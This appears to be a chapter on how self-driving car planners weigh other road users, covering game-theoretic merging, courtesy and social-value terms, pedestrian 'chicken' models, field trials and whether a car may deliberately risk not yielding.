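Traffic rules don't settle every situation. For example, when a driver wants to merge into a slow queue, nobody in the queue has to make room. A self-driving car in that queue needs some assumption about how other people will behave. If it assumes they are rivals who will take any space it leaves, it should stay close to the vehicle in front. But it can let the merging driver in if it assumes they are partners who will do the same for it.

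Drivers who assume that driving is a contest can help to make it one, and the same is true if they assume it is a joint task. Where nobody lets others in, drivers have to force their way in, which makes it seem sensible to guard the gap ahead. A large fleet of self-driving cars might shift a city's driving habits in either direction.

### Planning on other people's reactions

Many planners predict where each driver is heading and keep out of her way, which avoids the question of whether driving is a contest or a joint task. The Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh writes in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry commonly treats people like moving obstacles. A car that plans this way may wait a long time to merge in dense traffic, because it doesn't account for drivers who would brake to let it in.

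Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built those reactions into the plan. They first used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from recorded driving to the priorities that would make such driving sensible. This gave them a reward function for human drivers. In a simplified form of the notation on Sadigh and colleagues' poster, the planner then solves two problems, one inside the other:

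$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H) \qquad\qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

Here u_R is the car's movement, u_H is the human driver's, and each R is a reward. For every movement the car could make, the planner computes the driver's best response, then picks the movement that gives the car the highest reward given that response. The car leads and the human follows, as in the Stackelberg games described earlier.

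Nobody wrote any tactics into the code, but the planner found several:

- It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down.
- It blocked two lanes so that a driver would move into a third.
- It backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first.

The planner found the polite-looking move of backing up the same way it found the other two, by searching for actions that would make the driver behave in ways that increased the planner's reward.

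In a user study with real people driving the other car, the results suggested that the planner could produce the intended changes. This is evidence that a car can influence drivers, but whether it should depends on what they lose. Subtle influence may not work. In a driving simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues (2024), cars slowed briefly to signal their intentions to people about to overtake, but this had no measurable effect on the gaps those people accepted. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, suggest that the participants may not have noticed the slowing.

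The 2016 model is also one-sided because the human only reacts to the car. A real driver may speed up to discourage the car from cutting in. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that lets each side influence the other. It solves a simplified game that looks further ahead, then uses the result to guide its detailed short-range plan. It also allows for people who don't reason perfectly. Fisac and colleagues report safer and more effective driving than with existing methods.

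Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, went further and had the car probe people. Their planner is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about a driver as well as for making progress. At an intersection, the car inches forward to see whether it can go through. Human drivers do this too, and it often works. But the planner can also probe whether a driver is paying attention, and if she isn't, moving towards her creates the danger the car was checking for.

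### Charging the car for inconvenience

As planners got better at predicting reactions, they started to cut people off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, blame the cost function. It had been selfish all along, but this did little harm while cars stayed out of everyone's way. They propose adding a courtesy term:

$$\text{cost} = \text{own cost} + \lambda \times \max(0,\ \text{her cost} - \text{her baseline cost})$$

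"Her cost" is what the other driver suffers under the car's plan, the baseline is how well she could have done otherwise, and λ is a weight. The penalty never falls below zero, so the car gets no reward for making her better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues defend this by citing the psychological finding that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

They try three baselines for what she might have met instead: an empty road, a car that did everything it could to help her, or a car that kept doing what it was doing. When the car tries to merge in front of her, all three lead to the same result, because she would have carried on at her own speed in each case.

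The answers differ when she wants to turn right in front of a car coming from her left. Under the first two baselines, the car slows and lets her go. Under the third, the car goes first, and she loses nothing because she would have had to wait for it anyway. The choice of baseline therefore decides who had priority to begin with. Using the third everywhere would favour whoever is already moving, which suits a main road better than a car park.

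In the simulated merges, both cars started at the equivalent of about 19 mph. The selfish car cut in and made the human driver brake. As λ, the weight on courtesy, rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could hold her speed. When both cars started about 1 mph faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

Courtesy to one driver can come at another's expense. In one simulation, the self-driving car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. With a high λ, it first reversed to hold back the car behind it until an oncoming human driver had gone by. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once needs more work.

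*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy by behaviour instead of cost. The reward is 1 if the car leaves the other driver's likely behaviour unchanged, and it falls towards 0 as the two sets of probabilities move apart:

$$\text{courtesy} = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \sum_u P_{\text{without car}}(u)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{without car}}(u)}{P_{\text{with car}}(u)}$$

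Suppose a driver would hold her speed 90 per cent of the time if the self-driving car were not there, and brake otherwise. A merge that cuts the 90 per cent to 50 scores 0.69, and one that cuts it to 10 scores 0.17. This version needs no estimate of how much she minds, but it penalises any change in her plans, even one she would welcome.

Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in human drivers, using 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 of these to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, then tried to reproduce the other 53 with each. The version with the courtesy term came closer to what people had done and left more room for the driver behind.

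Adding a term always helps a formula fit the data used to build it, so the test on lane changes outside that data matters. The test is fairly good evidence that people don't drive as the selfish formula implies. It is weaker evidence of kindness, because a driver who leaves a big gap behind her also lowers her own risk of being hit. The selfish formula did include a term for distance to nearby cars, but it may not have captured drivers' fear of being hit very well.

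### The balance between self and other as an angle

Psychologists have a standard measure of how much a person weighs somebody else's gain against their own, called social value orientation. They ask people to divide rewards between themselves and another person, and express the answers as an angle. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to driving:

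$$\text{utility} = \cos\varphi \times \text{own reward} + \sin\varphi \times \text{other's reward}$$

Suppose merging now would save a car 4 seconds and delay the driver behind by 6. If waiting has a utility of zero, merging has a utility of 4 cos φ − 6 sin φ, which is zero where tan φ equals 4/6, at about 34 degrees.

| Orientation | Angle φ | Utility of merging | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 7.1 | merges |
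| Egoistic | 0° | 4.0 | merges |
| Prosocial | 45° | −1.4 | waits |
| Altruistic | 90° | −6.0 | waits |

A competitive driver counts another driver's loss as her own gain, and would lose a second to delay someone else by two. A prosocial driver gives both people's time equal weight, so she doesn't always give way. She would merge if it saved her 6 seconds and delayed the other driver by 4.

For this merge, the courtesy weight λ has the same effect as tan φ, so a courteous car also stops merging when λ passes two thirds. The two measures differ when a car could do someone a favour. Suppose letting someone in delays the car by 2 seconds and saves her 10. A car with any angle above about 11 degrees lets her in. Under the third baseline, a courteous car never lets her in, however high its λ, because driving on adds nothing to the wait she already had.

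Several of the views in this debate can be placed on the scale, at least when only two people are involved. A car that serves only its passenger sits at 0 degrees, one that minimises total delay sits at 45, and one that puts pedestrians first sits above 45. Tolksdorf's planner with the collective cost, which averages the risk to the car and the risk to others, is also at 45. The scale can't represent right of way, because its formula includes only gains and losses, not who was entitled to go.

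### Reading a driver's angle from her movements

A car can't give the driver in the next lane a questionnaire. Schwarting and colleagues instead have it work out her angle as she drives:

1. Learn from recorded traffic what drivers generally want, such as progress and comfort.
2. Predict the path the driver would take at each of many possible angles.
3. Compare the predictions with her actual path and keep the angle that fits best.
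4. Use that angle to predict what she will do next, and update it as she moves.

They tested this on 92 merges into congested motorway traffic, comparing the prediction error with that of a simple model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers cut the error by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle cut it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25 per cent.

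The error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, so a 25 per cent cut means the typical distance fell by about 13 per cent. That is still useful in a tight merge. Most of the improvement came from adding the angles rather than from the game.

Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, both drivers looked egoistic at first, and the driver already in the lane left no gap. A few seconds later she dropped back and looked more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, she moved closer again and looked egoistic.

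It seems odd to call something a person's values if it changes twice within a few seconds. Perhaps she dropped back because she was afraid of a crash. A planner that learned the same rewards for everybody would also mistake hurry for selfishness. In the example above, a late driver who counts each of her own seconds double will merge if her angle is anything up to 53 degrees, but the planner will estimate that it is below 34. The angle is probably best understood as a compact way to predict movement, which is all that the 25 per cent figure supports.

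The planner also takes time to estimate the angle well. In a simulated merge, its estimate stayed uncertain until the two cars were close enough to affect each other, then quickly settled near the true value. Schwarting and colleagues tested left turns only in simulation. Two egoistic cars drove on, a third car slowed down, and the self-driving car turned in the gap. This was a fair demonstration of the method, but the third car slowed down because they had programmed it to be altruistic.

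### When the pedestrian has to guess

Pedestrians have the same problem in reverse, because they can't see what a car's planner is designed to prioritize. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, model a pedestrian who crosses illegally in front of a self-driving car. Some cars prioritize people outside the car, and the rest prioritize their passengers. The pedestrian knows the share of each kind on the road, but not which kind is approaching.

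Call her payoff c if she goes and the car stops, e if she waits, and a if the car hits her. If outsider-first cars stop for her and passenger-first cars don't, stepping out is worth it only when the share p of outsider-first cars is high enough:

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,a \ \geq\ e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \ \geq\ \frac{e-a}{c-a}$$

Below that share, the only equilibrium is that she waits and both kinds of car go. Above it, there are two equilibria. In one she waits for every car, and in the other she steps out and the outsider-first cars stop. Local custom determines which one occurs.

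Yoo and Slavkovik conclude that a mixture of outsider-first and passenger-first cars would protect pedestrians and still discourage them from stepping out at will. They suggest keeping the outsider-first share just below 100 per cent. In the earlier figures, a pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting, and being hit counts as losing 1,000,000. The threshold is therefore 99.9995 per cent, so one passenger-first car in 200,000 would be enough to keep her on the pavement.

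Real pedestrians are bolder than those in the model. They step out in front of human drivers, even though some don't stop, because they can see whether a car is slowing down. The model leaves out this information by making both sides choose at the same moment.

The passenger-first cars in the model are also worse than their name suggests, because they would have a minor collision with a pedestrian rather than stop. Yoo and Slavkovik say that they are modelling dilemmas, and that such cars would yield at marked crossings in normal traffic. But putting passengers first doesn't require hitting anybody, and regulators are unlikely to approve a car designed to hit a pedestrian rather than stop. Yoo and Slavkovik also hope that manufacturers will advertise their cars' priorities. If they did, a pedestrian who recognised the make would know the car's priorities and would no longer face the uncertainty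 that is meant to keep her on the pavement.

### How people treat each other on the road

Schwarting and colleagues cite research in which about half of people come out as prosocial on social value tests and about 40 per cent as individualistic. In these tests, people divide rewards in a laboratory, which is quite different from driving, but observations of traffic also show a good deal of cooperation.

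Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) studied encounters between drivers and pedestrians in the United States. According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, both sides exchanged signals in 60 per cent of these encounters, usually near the start. Two-way exchanges while moving were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, presumably because the rules there had already settled who would go. Signalling shows that people coordinate, but it needn't be friendly, since the drivers in Tbilisi who speed up towards a zebra crossing are also signalling.

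Zhang and Theisen (2025) studied junctions in Germany where traffic from the right has priority. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule. But all road users gave up priority more readily when they arrived later or were turning right, or when the other person was already near the middle of the road. Giving way to someone halfway across is considerate, but it also clears the junction fastest, so a selfish person might well do it too.

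Experience doesn't necessarily make drivers more generous. A 2025 study of a Swedish intersection by Mohammadi and colleagues found that professional drivers were less likely than others to yield to cyclists. If that holds elsewhere, a planner trained on recordings of taxi drivers would drive skillfully but yield to cyclists less often than the average driver.

Customs also differ between places. In the studies described earlier, Norwegian drivers mostly gave cyclists more priority than the law does, while drivers in Ningbo often gave e-bikes less. The studies used different methods and looked at different kinds of crossing, so we can't use them to rank the two places. But they do suggest that a planner should learn its expectations from the traffic where it drives.

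Schwarting and colleagues also cite findings that people reciprocate and that this helps them cooperate. On the road, a driver usually has to return a favour to someone other than the person who did it, though a commuter could return one to a fleet whose cars she meets every morning.

### Common and opposed interests in one meeting

The merge can be both a contest and a joint task. If the car and the other driver go for the same space, they crash. Suppose that is as bad for each of them as losing 1,000 seconds. If the car goes first, the other driver loses 6 seconds. If she goes first, the car loses 4. Each therefore gains at least 994 seconds by avoiding a crash, and at most 6 by going first rather than second. Schelling called such situations mixed-motive games.

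How much they disagree about who goes first depends on their angles. The merging car prefers to go first if its angle is below 34 degrees. The driver in the lane prefers to let it in only if hers is above 56 degrees, because she would lose 6 seconds to save it 4. If both are egoistic, both prefer to go first. If both are prosocial, at 45 degrees, and agree about the times, they share the goal of wasting the least time overall, so both prefer that the car wait.

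More generosity than that can make things worse. In the earlier Chicken example, someone who yields alone loses 5 seconds, and in a stand-off each side loses 3. Someone at 90 degrees considers only the other person's delay. If they go first, the other person loses 5 seconds, and if they yield, the other person loses 3 or nothing, so they always yield. Two such altruists lose 6 seconds between them, when they would have lost only 5 if either had gone first. Even people who care only about each other's delay therefore need a custom for who goes first.

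### Whether expecting selfishness justifies it

Schwarting and colleagues' algorithm estimates everyone else's angle in one step and chooses the car's own in the next. The mathematics doesn't require the two to match. The researchers say that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car, but also that users could set the angle, or that it could become more competitive during merges, as it does in people. They argue for imitating people because human drivers can understand and respond to a car that behaves as they expect.

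Predictability is a benefit, but a car can be both predictable and considerate if it signals early and moves smoothly. Sun and colleagues are more careful on this point, warning that learning from human data gives a model of how people drive, which might not be how a car should drive.

Expecting another person to be selfish should affect a car's judgment of what is safe, but not how much weight it gives that person's time. Suppose turning left would save a prosocial car 10 seconds and delay an oncoming driver by 3. The car gives her 3 seconds full weight whether or not it expects her to yield. It turns if she seems likely to slow down and waits if she seems likely to keep coming, because turning then might cause a crash.

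The planner can detect only movement, so if it gave pushy drivers less consideration on the grounds that they deserve less, it would also penalize someone rushing to hospital. Doing so is also unlikely to teach pushy drivers better habits, because a driver who isn't let in probably won't work out why.

Good predictions are a bigger worry in a selfish planner, because it can exploit the kindness it predicts. An egoistic car that expects the oncoming driver to brake will turn even if this saves it 1 second and delays her by 10. Crosato (2023), in *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, trained simulated cars at various angles to deal with simulated pedestrians. The car at 80 degrees yielded, and the car at 40 behaved inconsistently. The car at 0 degrees could distinguish pedestrians whose behaviour it could exploit from those who were a hazard. Crosato reports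 no collisions, so crash records would not have revealed these differences in behaviour.

The case for a competitive car is weakest when nobody is inside it. Sun and colleagues suggest a higher courtesy weight for cars without passengers, which seems right. An empty robotaxi that pushes into a queue makes a person behind it wait so that its owner can collect the next fare a few seconds sooner.

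## Whether people exploit a car that always gives way

A selfish planner can exploit considerate people, and people may likewise exploit a considerate car. If self-driving cars stop for anyone who steps in front of them, pedestrians might no longer wait, and a car on a busy street might hardly move, a problem roboticists call freezing. Some engineers cite this risk to argue for less accommodating cars, so it matters whether people behave this way.

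### Why pedestrians might stop waiting

In the best-known version of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) points out that pedestrians now usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians know they can safely step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

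Using the earlier Chicken numbers, a pedestrian who considers being hit as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds should cross first only if the chance that the car keeps going is below about 1 in 333,000. Nobody can be that sure that a human driver will stop, but she might feel that sure about a car designed to stop, though sensors fail too.

Millard-Ball expects others to take advantage as well. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars could cut in front of each other, since the car behind will brake. The possible futures look like this:

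- **Streets given over to walking.** People cross wherever they like, children play basketball on residential streets, and cars drop passengers at the edge of busy shopping districts. Millard-Ball welcomes this one.
- **Streets defended for traffic.** Cities remove crosswalks, put up fences along the pavement and punish jaywalkers.
- **Slow adoption.** According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball also found that this disadvantage in city traffic may put people off self-driving cars.

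Some of what he describes isn't exploitation. A pedestrian who makes a car stop at a crosswalk is only using a right she was previously too frightened to use. "Exploitation" better describes stepping out where the car has priority, or stepping out just to watch it brake.

The argument is a thought experiment. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that Millard-Ball hadn't tried it himself, because he would "always see them a bit too late".

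How badly a car freezes depends on how many people cross. Suppose pedestrians always go first and arrive at random, λ of them per second on average, and the car needs a gap of g seconds to get through. Its average wait is:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{e^{\lambda g} - 1 - \lambda g}{\lambda}$$

| A pedestrian arrives every | Average wait for a 6-second gap |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 13 seconds |
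| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.6 minutes |

A car that always gives way loses little time on a quiet street but could get stuck outside a railway station. In practice, pedestrians often walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps between groups, and some would wave the car through.

### Chicken, one square at a time

The Chicken game described earlier has a single decision, but a pedestrian and a car can watch each other as they approach. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, proposed a model that spreads the decision over the whole approach, now called Sequential Chicken:

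1. The car and the pedestrian head for the same spot, and the model divides each path into squares.
2. On every turn, both choose at the same moment to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). Neither can stop, swerve or signal.
3. If one moves slowly while the other moves fast, the fast one gets ahead and passes first.
4. If both make the same choice, they are still level but closer together, and they play again.
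5. If they are still level when they reach the spot, they collide.

The solution works backwards from the end. Call the squares left y for the car and x for the pedestrian. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, write the value of each position as the value of a small game whose four outcomes are the positions that could come next:

$$v(y,x) = \text{value of} \begin{bmatrix} v(y-1,\,x-1) & v(y-1,\,x-2) \\ v(y-2,\,x-1) & v(y-2,\,x-2) \end{bmatrix}$$

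The top row shows the car moving slowly, and the left column shows the pedestrian moving slowly. A crash has a fixed penalty, so the values in the last squares are known, and a computer can fill in the rest one step at a time.

A simplified version is short enough to solve by hand. Suppose the two are alike and start level, each slow move costs half a second, and a single slow move against a fast one settles who goes first. Let V be each side's expected loss when both are n squares away, and q the chance that the other moves fast. As in the one-round game, each side leaves the choice to chance only if moving fast and moving slowly cost the same, which gives:

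$$q_n = \frac{0.5 + V_{n-1}}{V_{n-2} + V_{n-1}} \qquad\qquad V_n = q_n V_{n-2}$$

At zero squares and one square, V is the cost of a crash. The chance that each side slows down is then:

| Squares away | If a crash costs 3 seconds | If a crash costs 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 41% |
| 8 | 18% | 57% |
| 4 | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |

When the penalty for a crash is higher, both sides start slowing down much earlier. In meetings that begin 12 squares away, they collide about 7 per cent of the time with the lower penalty and 0.6 per cent with the higher one.

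Fox and colleagues conclude that the best strategy for both sides must allow some chance of a collision, as long as the car and the pedestrian can show their intentions only through their positions. If the car were certain to slow down, the pedestrian would lose nothing by moving fast every time, so she slows down only because the car might not. Camara and Fox call this chance of a collision a credible threat. It can be very small. If a crash counts as losing 1,000,000 seconds and the two start far enough apart, the simplified version produces at most about one collision in 4 million meetings.

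That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that nobody can stop, which the researchers adopted so that every game would end. A real car can stop when it detects that the pedestrian isn't slowing down. Its threat is credible only once it is too close to stop, and a careful car tries to avoid that position when someone is about to cross.

### Twenty-seven people and a very slow car

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the model on a real vehicle that carried one person and moved at 0.2 metres a second, or about half a mile an hour. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times, putting one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to the car's speed. The car used the model to choose its moves, and the model counted a crash as a loss of 100 seconds. The passenger held down a switch and could stop the car at once by letting go.

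The researchers recorded 5,773 data points. In 572 of them, the pedestrian and the car would have collided if both had kept going, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these contested cases. This figure is weak evidence of who has the advantage, because the experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. These adjustments were meant to produce close contests, and they push the result towards an even split.

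How the pedestrians slowed down is more informative. Few had slowed when they were 4 metres from the collision point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it if the car hadn't slowed first. The model reproduced this pattern best when the penalty for a crash was set to 3 seconds of the pedestrian's time.

Taken literally, that preference means someone would let a car hit them to avoid a four-second wait. Soni and Fox think the figure is low because the car could hardly hurt anyone and an operator was ready to stop it. In the model, coming uncomfortably close also counts as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly measure discomfort. The experiment shows that when little is at stake, people trade time against closeness roughly as the model predicts, but it can't show what they would risk in front of a car doing 20 mph.

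Earlier experiments also suggest that the figure depends on the setting. Camara and Fox report that pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory treated a crash as equivalent to a delay of about 3 seconds. When people met a virtual car in a headset, the figure was close to infinite, because they cared about avoiding the collision and hardly at all about time. Soni and Fox present their experiment as real-world validation of the virtual reality studies, but the results differ too much to support each other very well.

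The experiment also had no car that always gave way, so it didn't test whether such a car would freeze. The closest evidence is incidental and comes from three emergency stops that the operator made in 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without that protection. A few people seem to cross more aggressively when they know that something will stop the car.

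### Whether the stronger side yields less

A collision harms a pedestrian much more than it harms the car. Soni and Fox say that in the Sequential Chicken model, this difference makes the car less likely to yield but doesn't change the pedestrian's behaviour. Camara and Fox say instead that the pedestrian, as the weaker side, yields more. In both accounts, the car goes first more often.

The one-round game gave the opposite result, because each player's behaviour depended on how bad a crash would be for the other player. The same is true of the simplified sequential game. Suppose a crash is as bad as a 3-second delay for the car and a 100-second delay for the pedestrian. To keep the car indifferent between its choices, the pedestrian must follow the 3-second column of the table, while the car follows the 100-second column. At 12 squares, the pedestrian slows down 5 per cent of the time and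 the car 41 per cent, even though a crash is less bad for the car.

The published model has an extra rule for choosing between equilibria, which may explain the difference. The 2026 experiment can't settle the matter, because Soni and Fox assumed equal costs when they fitted the model. Everyday experience supports Camara and Fox's claim, since drivers do use the size of their vehicles to go first. Camara and Fox add that this can make it rational for someone in a hurry to buy a heavy SUV, until everybody else buys one too. They suggest taxes or other penalties to prevent this arms race.

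### What people have done on real streets

Two Norwegian trials gave people months to get used to self-driving shuttles, small buses that drove no faster than a cyclist and had a steward on board. Bjørnskau and colleagues predicted three phases. People would be wary at first. After two or three months, they would learn that the shuttles always stop, and they would start going ahead of them. Later they might become considerate again, because it feels wrong to bully the weak.

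The researchers interviewed pedestrians and cyclists in Oslo and in Kongsberg, a town of 22,000, once before the shuttles started and three times afterwards. Most people in Kongsberg said they gave way to the shuttle, and the second phase never clearly appeared. Only the Oslo cyclists changed as predicted. Between June and September 2019, the share who said they never yielded rose from 3 to 30 per cent. The June sample had 32 cyclists, so 3 per cent is one person, but the average answer also shifted by more than chance would easily explain. Even then, a clear majority of Oslo cyclists thought people should give way to the shuttle rather than force it to stop.

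Bjørnskau and colleagues offer several reasons why the prediction mostly failed:

- Between 15 and 25 per cent of people weren't sure that the shuttle would stop.
- The Oslo shuttles ran in the rush hour, so commuters could learn their habits, while the Kongsberg ones stopped at 2 p.m.
- In a small town, someone on the shuttle may recognise a pedestrian who behaves badly.
- In a pedestrian street, stepping aside is so easy that people may not care who goes first.

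The first reason looks the strongest, because video from the Oslo trial shows that people were right to be unsure. In *Interact or counteract*, De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) coded several thousand encounters at five places along the route. The shuttles failed to yield to pedestrians in 20 of 78 encounters at one set of crossings and in 16 of 32 at another. Human drivers at the same places did about as badly. When turning right, the shuttles also cut in front of 23 of the 61 cyclists they met.

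The same videos contained only 21 instances of ignorant or aggressive behaviour towards the shuttles. Some pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of a shuttle, and a person on an electric scooter rode in a circle around one. Outside the filmed periods, the operator said, a cyclist forced a shuttle to stop almost every day for a while by riding close past it. In the shared spaces, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians walking towards a shuttle moved out of its way.

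These results are reassuring about people's manners, but they barely test Millard-Ball's prediction, which is about a car that reliably gives way. Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that people may exploit the shuttles more as the shuttles get better at stopping. They cite a German study by Şahin and colleagues (2022) that is closer to the situation Millard-Ball had in mind. In that study, pedestrians yielded less after the researchers told them that the cars would always yield.

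Researchers who worry about freezing sometimes overstate the evidence. Soni and Fox write that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a vehicle that always stops, and cite a 2019 video study by Madigan and colleagues. But according to De Ceunynck and colleagues, that study found that pedestrians and cyclists in France and Greece left self-driving shuttles as much space as they could, and that risky behaviour was more likely where the road layout kept everyone close together.

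Cars without a steward have been on American streets long enough for residents to know them well. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed people in US cities where such cars operate. The most common responses were to take more care, let the cars pass, and wave or stare at them. Some road users cut them off, slowed them down or crossed recklessly in front of them, though interviews can't show how often this happens.

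*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Guangzhou, China, in which 33 people walked back and forth over a zebra crossing for 20 minutes among ordinary traffic and robotaxis. Their trust in the robotaxis rose. People who admitted to being careless or less courteous on foot trusted the robotaxis more than others did. Chang and colleagues suggest that such people see robotaxis stop for them more often than people who always let cars go first do.

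If so, the boldest pedestrians will learn first, and others may copy them. People already pick up this kind of local knowledge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing a busy street calmly while tourists hesitate and dash. But the Guangzhou study measured trust with a questionnaire, and people may trust a car that stops without taking advantage of it.

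Drivers have reacted worse than pedestrians in at least one place. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) found more risky overtaking near a shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. The most worrying kind happens at a crossing, when the shuttle stops for a pedestrian and a driver behind endangers her by going round it, possibly without seeing her. The researchers attribute the overtaking to the shuttle's very low speed, the queues behind it and its unclear signals. Impatience explains this better than any calculation about who will yield.

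On this evidence, some people exploit self-driving vehicles, but most don't, at least while the vehicles are rare and their behaviour is uncertain. Waymo's much larger fleet hasn't come to a standstill, but the company has made its cars more assertive, so this doesn't show how a car that always gave way would fare.

### Threats, fines, fences and manners

Camara and Fox think it would be unethical for a car to provoke crashes deliberately, so they look for less harmful penalties. A car could sound its horn or spray water at people who block it on purpose. Camara and Fox themselves explore having the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by coming too close. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who described an intimate zone within 45 centimetres of a person and a personal zone out to 1.2 metres.

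A milder penalty must be more frequent to have the same effect. On the earlier figures, a car that could hit the pedestrian would need to keep going instead of giving way only once in 333,000 meetings. If the car could only frighten her, and she minded the fright as much as losing 30 seconds, it would have to keep going about once in nine meetings.

If cars scared pedestrians to deter them from stepping out, they would frighten a lot of people, many of whom had done nothing wrong. Schreiber was only crossing the road when a Waymo startled him. An old man who can't jump back would suffer more than the teenager the engineers had in mind. A car that comes within half a metre of someone may also hit her if she stumbles.

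In theory, a small fine could deter pedestrians from holding up self-driving cars. At the US government's value of 21.80 dollars an hour, 5 seconds of a pedestrian's time is worth about 3 cents, so a 50-dollar fine would outweigh the saving even if only one offender in 1,600 had to pay it. But offenders are hard to identify. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, considers having robotaxis record offenders and computers identify their faces, and concludes that no Western city would accept it. Meanwhile, Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. Fines also can't deter people who hold up cars lawfully, and they may account for much of the delay.

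Separate lanes or fences would work where there is room for them. But fences would make pedestrians walk further to cross, even though the cars are new to the streets. The article describes separation as too slow and expensive for existing cities, and recommends relying on social norms instead. People would come to see blocking a robotaxi as rude, as they did smoking in restaurants, because it delays passengers such as a nurse on her way to work.

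This has the best support from field evidence, though it may sound naive. Majorities in both Norwegian trials said that people should let the shuttle go. It is less certain that they would be as generous to an empty robotaxi owned by a large company. The article also suggests loud alarms and a remote operator who tells offenders off through a loudspeaker, but these would disturb everyone nearby.

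At the busiest crossings, an ordinary traffic light would do more than any of these. If someone arrives every second, pedestrians and cars need a way to take turns, even if everyone is considerate.

### Whether a designer may keep a chance of not yielding

The argument for programming cars to sometimes not yield is that the chance could be tiny. Every moving car puts people at some risk, and pedestrians are already cautious because human drivers don't reliably yield. One collision in 4 million contested meetings may seem acceptable if it lets cars get through a city.

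But a fleet with a million such encounters a day would then hit somebody about every four days. Engineers reduce the ordinary risk of a crash whenever they improve the sensors or the brakes, but they would have to leave this deliberate risk in place, because it deters people only while it exists.

The threat also works only on people who know about it. A company would have to announce that its cars sometimes don't stop, and the announcement wouldn't deter a small child or someone too drunk to care, even though they would face the same risk as everyone else.

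The duty of care supports the same conclusion, because it can excuse a car for breaking a traffic rule to avoid a collision, but not for choosing to risk one.

A self-driving car does not have to stop for everyone who might want to cross. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to edge through pedestrians. A car can signal people to make room by creeping forward, ready to stop at any moment, without being programmed to hit anyone who stays put. A car that has priority may also drive on past someone waiting on the pavement. But if that person is in the road and the car can still stop, its designers may not program it to keep going on the chance that she will get out of the way.

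A pedestrian could exploit a car that always gives way, but only if it has room to stop. At 25 mph a car needs more than 14 metres, even if it reacts in half a second and brakes hard, so stepping out closer than that is dangerous even when the car is designed to give way. At 12 mph it needs less than 5 metres. People on slow streets will therefore be able to step out almost whenever they like, which is roughly what Millard-Ball was hoping for.

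## How the chosen values get into the machine

Even if carmakers, cyclists and lawmakers agreed on whom a self-driving car should serve, engineers would still have to turn that agreement into an objective that software can follow. They can set the objective's weights by hand, have the software copy human drivers, or let it learn by trial and error in a simulator. Any of these methods can produce a car that serves different people from those the engineers intended.

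### Weights that accept too much risk

A crash penalty can look heavy and still allow dangerous driving. If a planner gains 1 point for every metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a crash, a 1 per cent chance of a crash lowers its expected score by 10 points, which is what it gains by moving 10 metres. It will therefore take a crash risk of up to 1 per cent to get 10 metres further. Over a whole trip, it scores better by driving than by staying parked as long as it covers more than one kilometre per crash.

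The engineers would need a crash penalty of 500 million points to rule out a car that crashes more than once every 500,000 kilometres. If they used the US government's values for time and for preventing a death, they would have to set the penalty for killing someone at about 31 billion points for a car that carries one passenger at 50 km/h.

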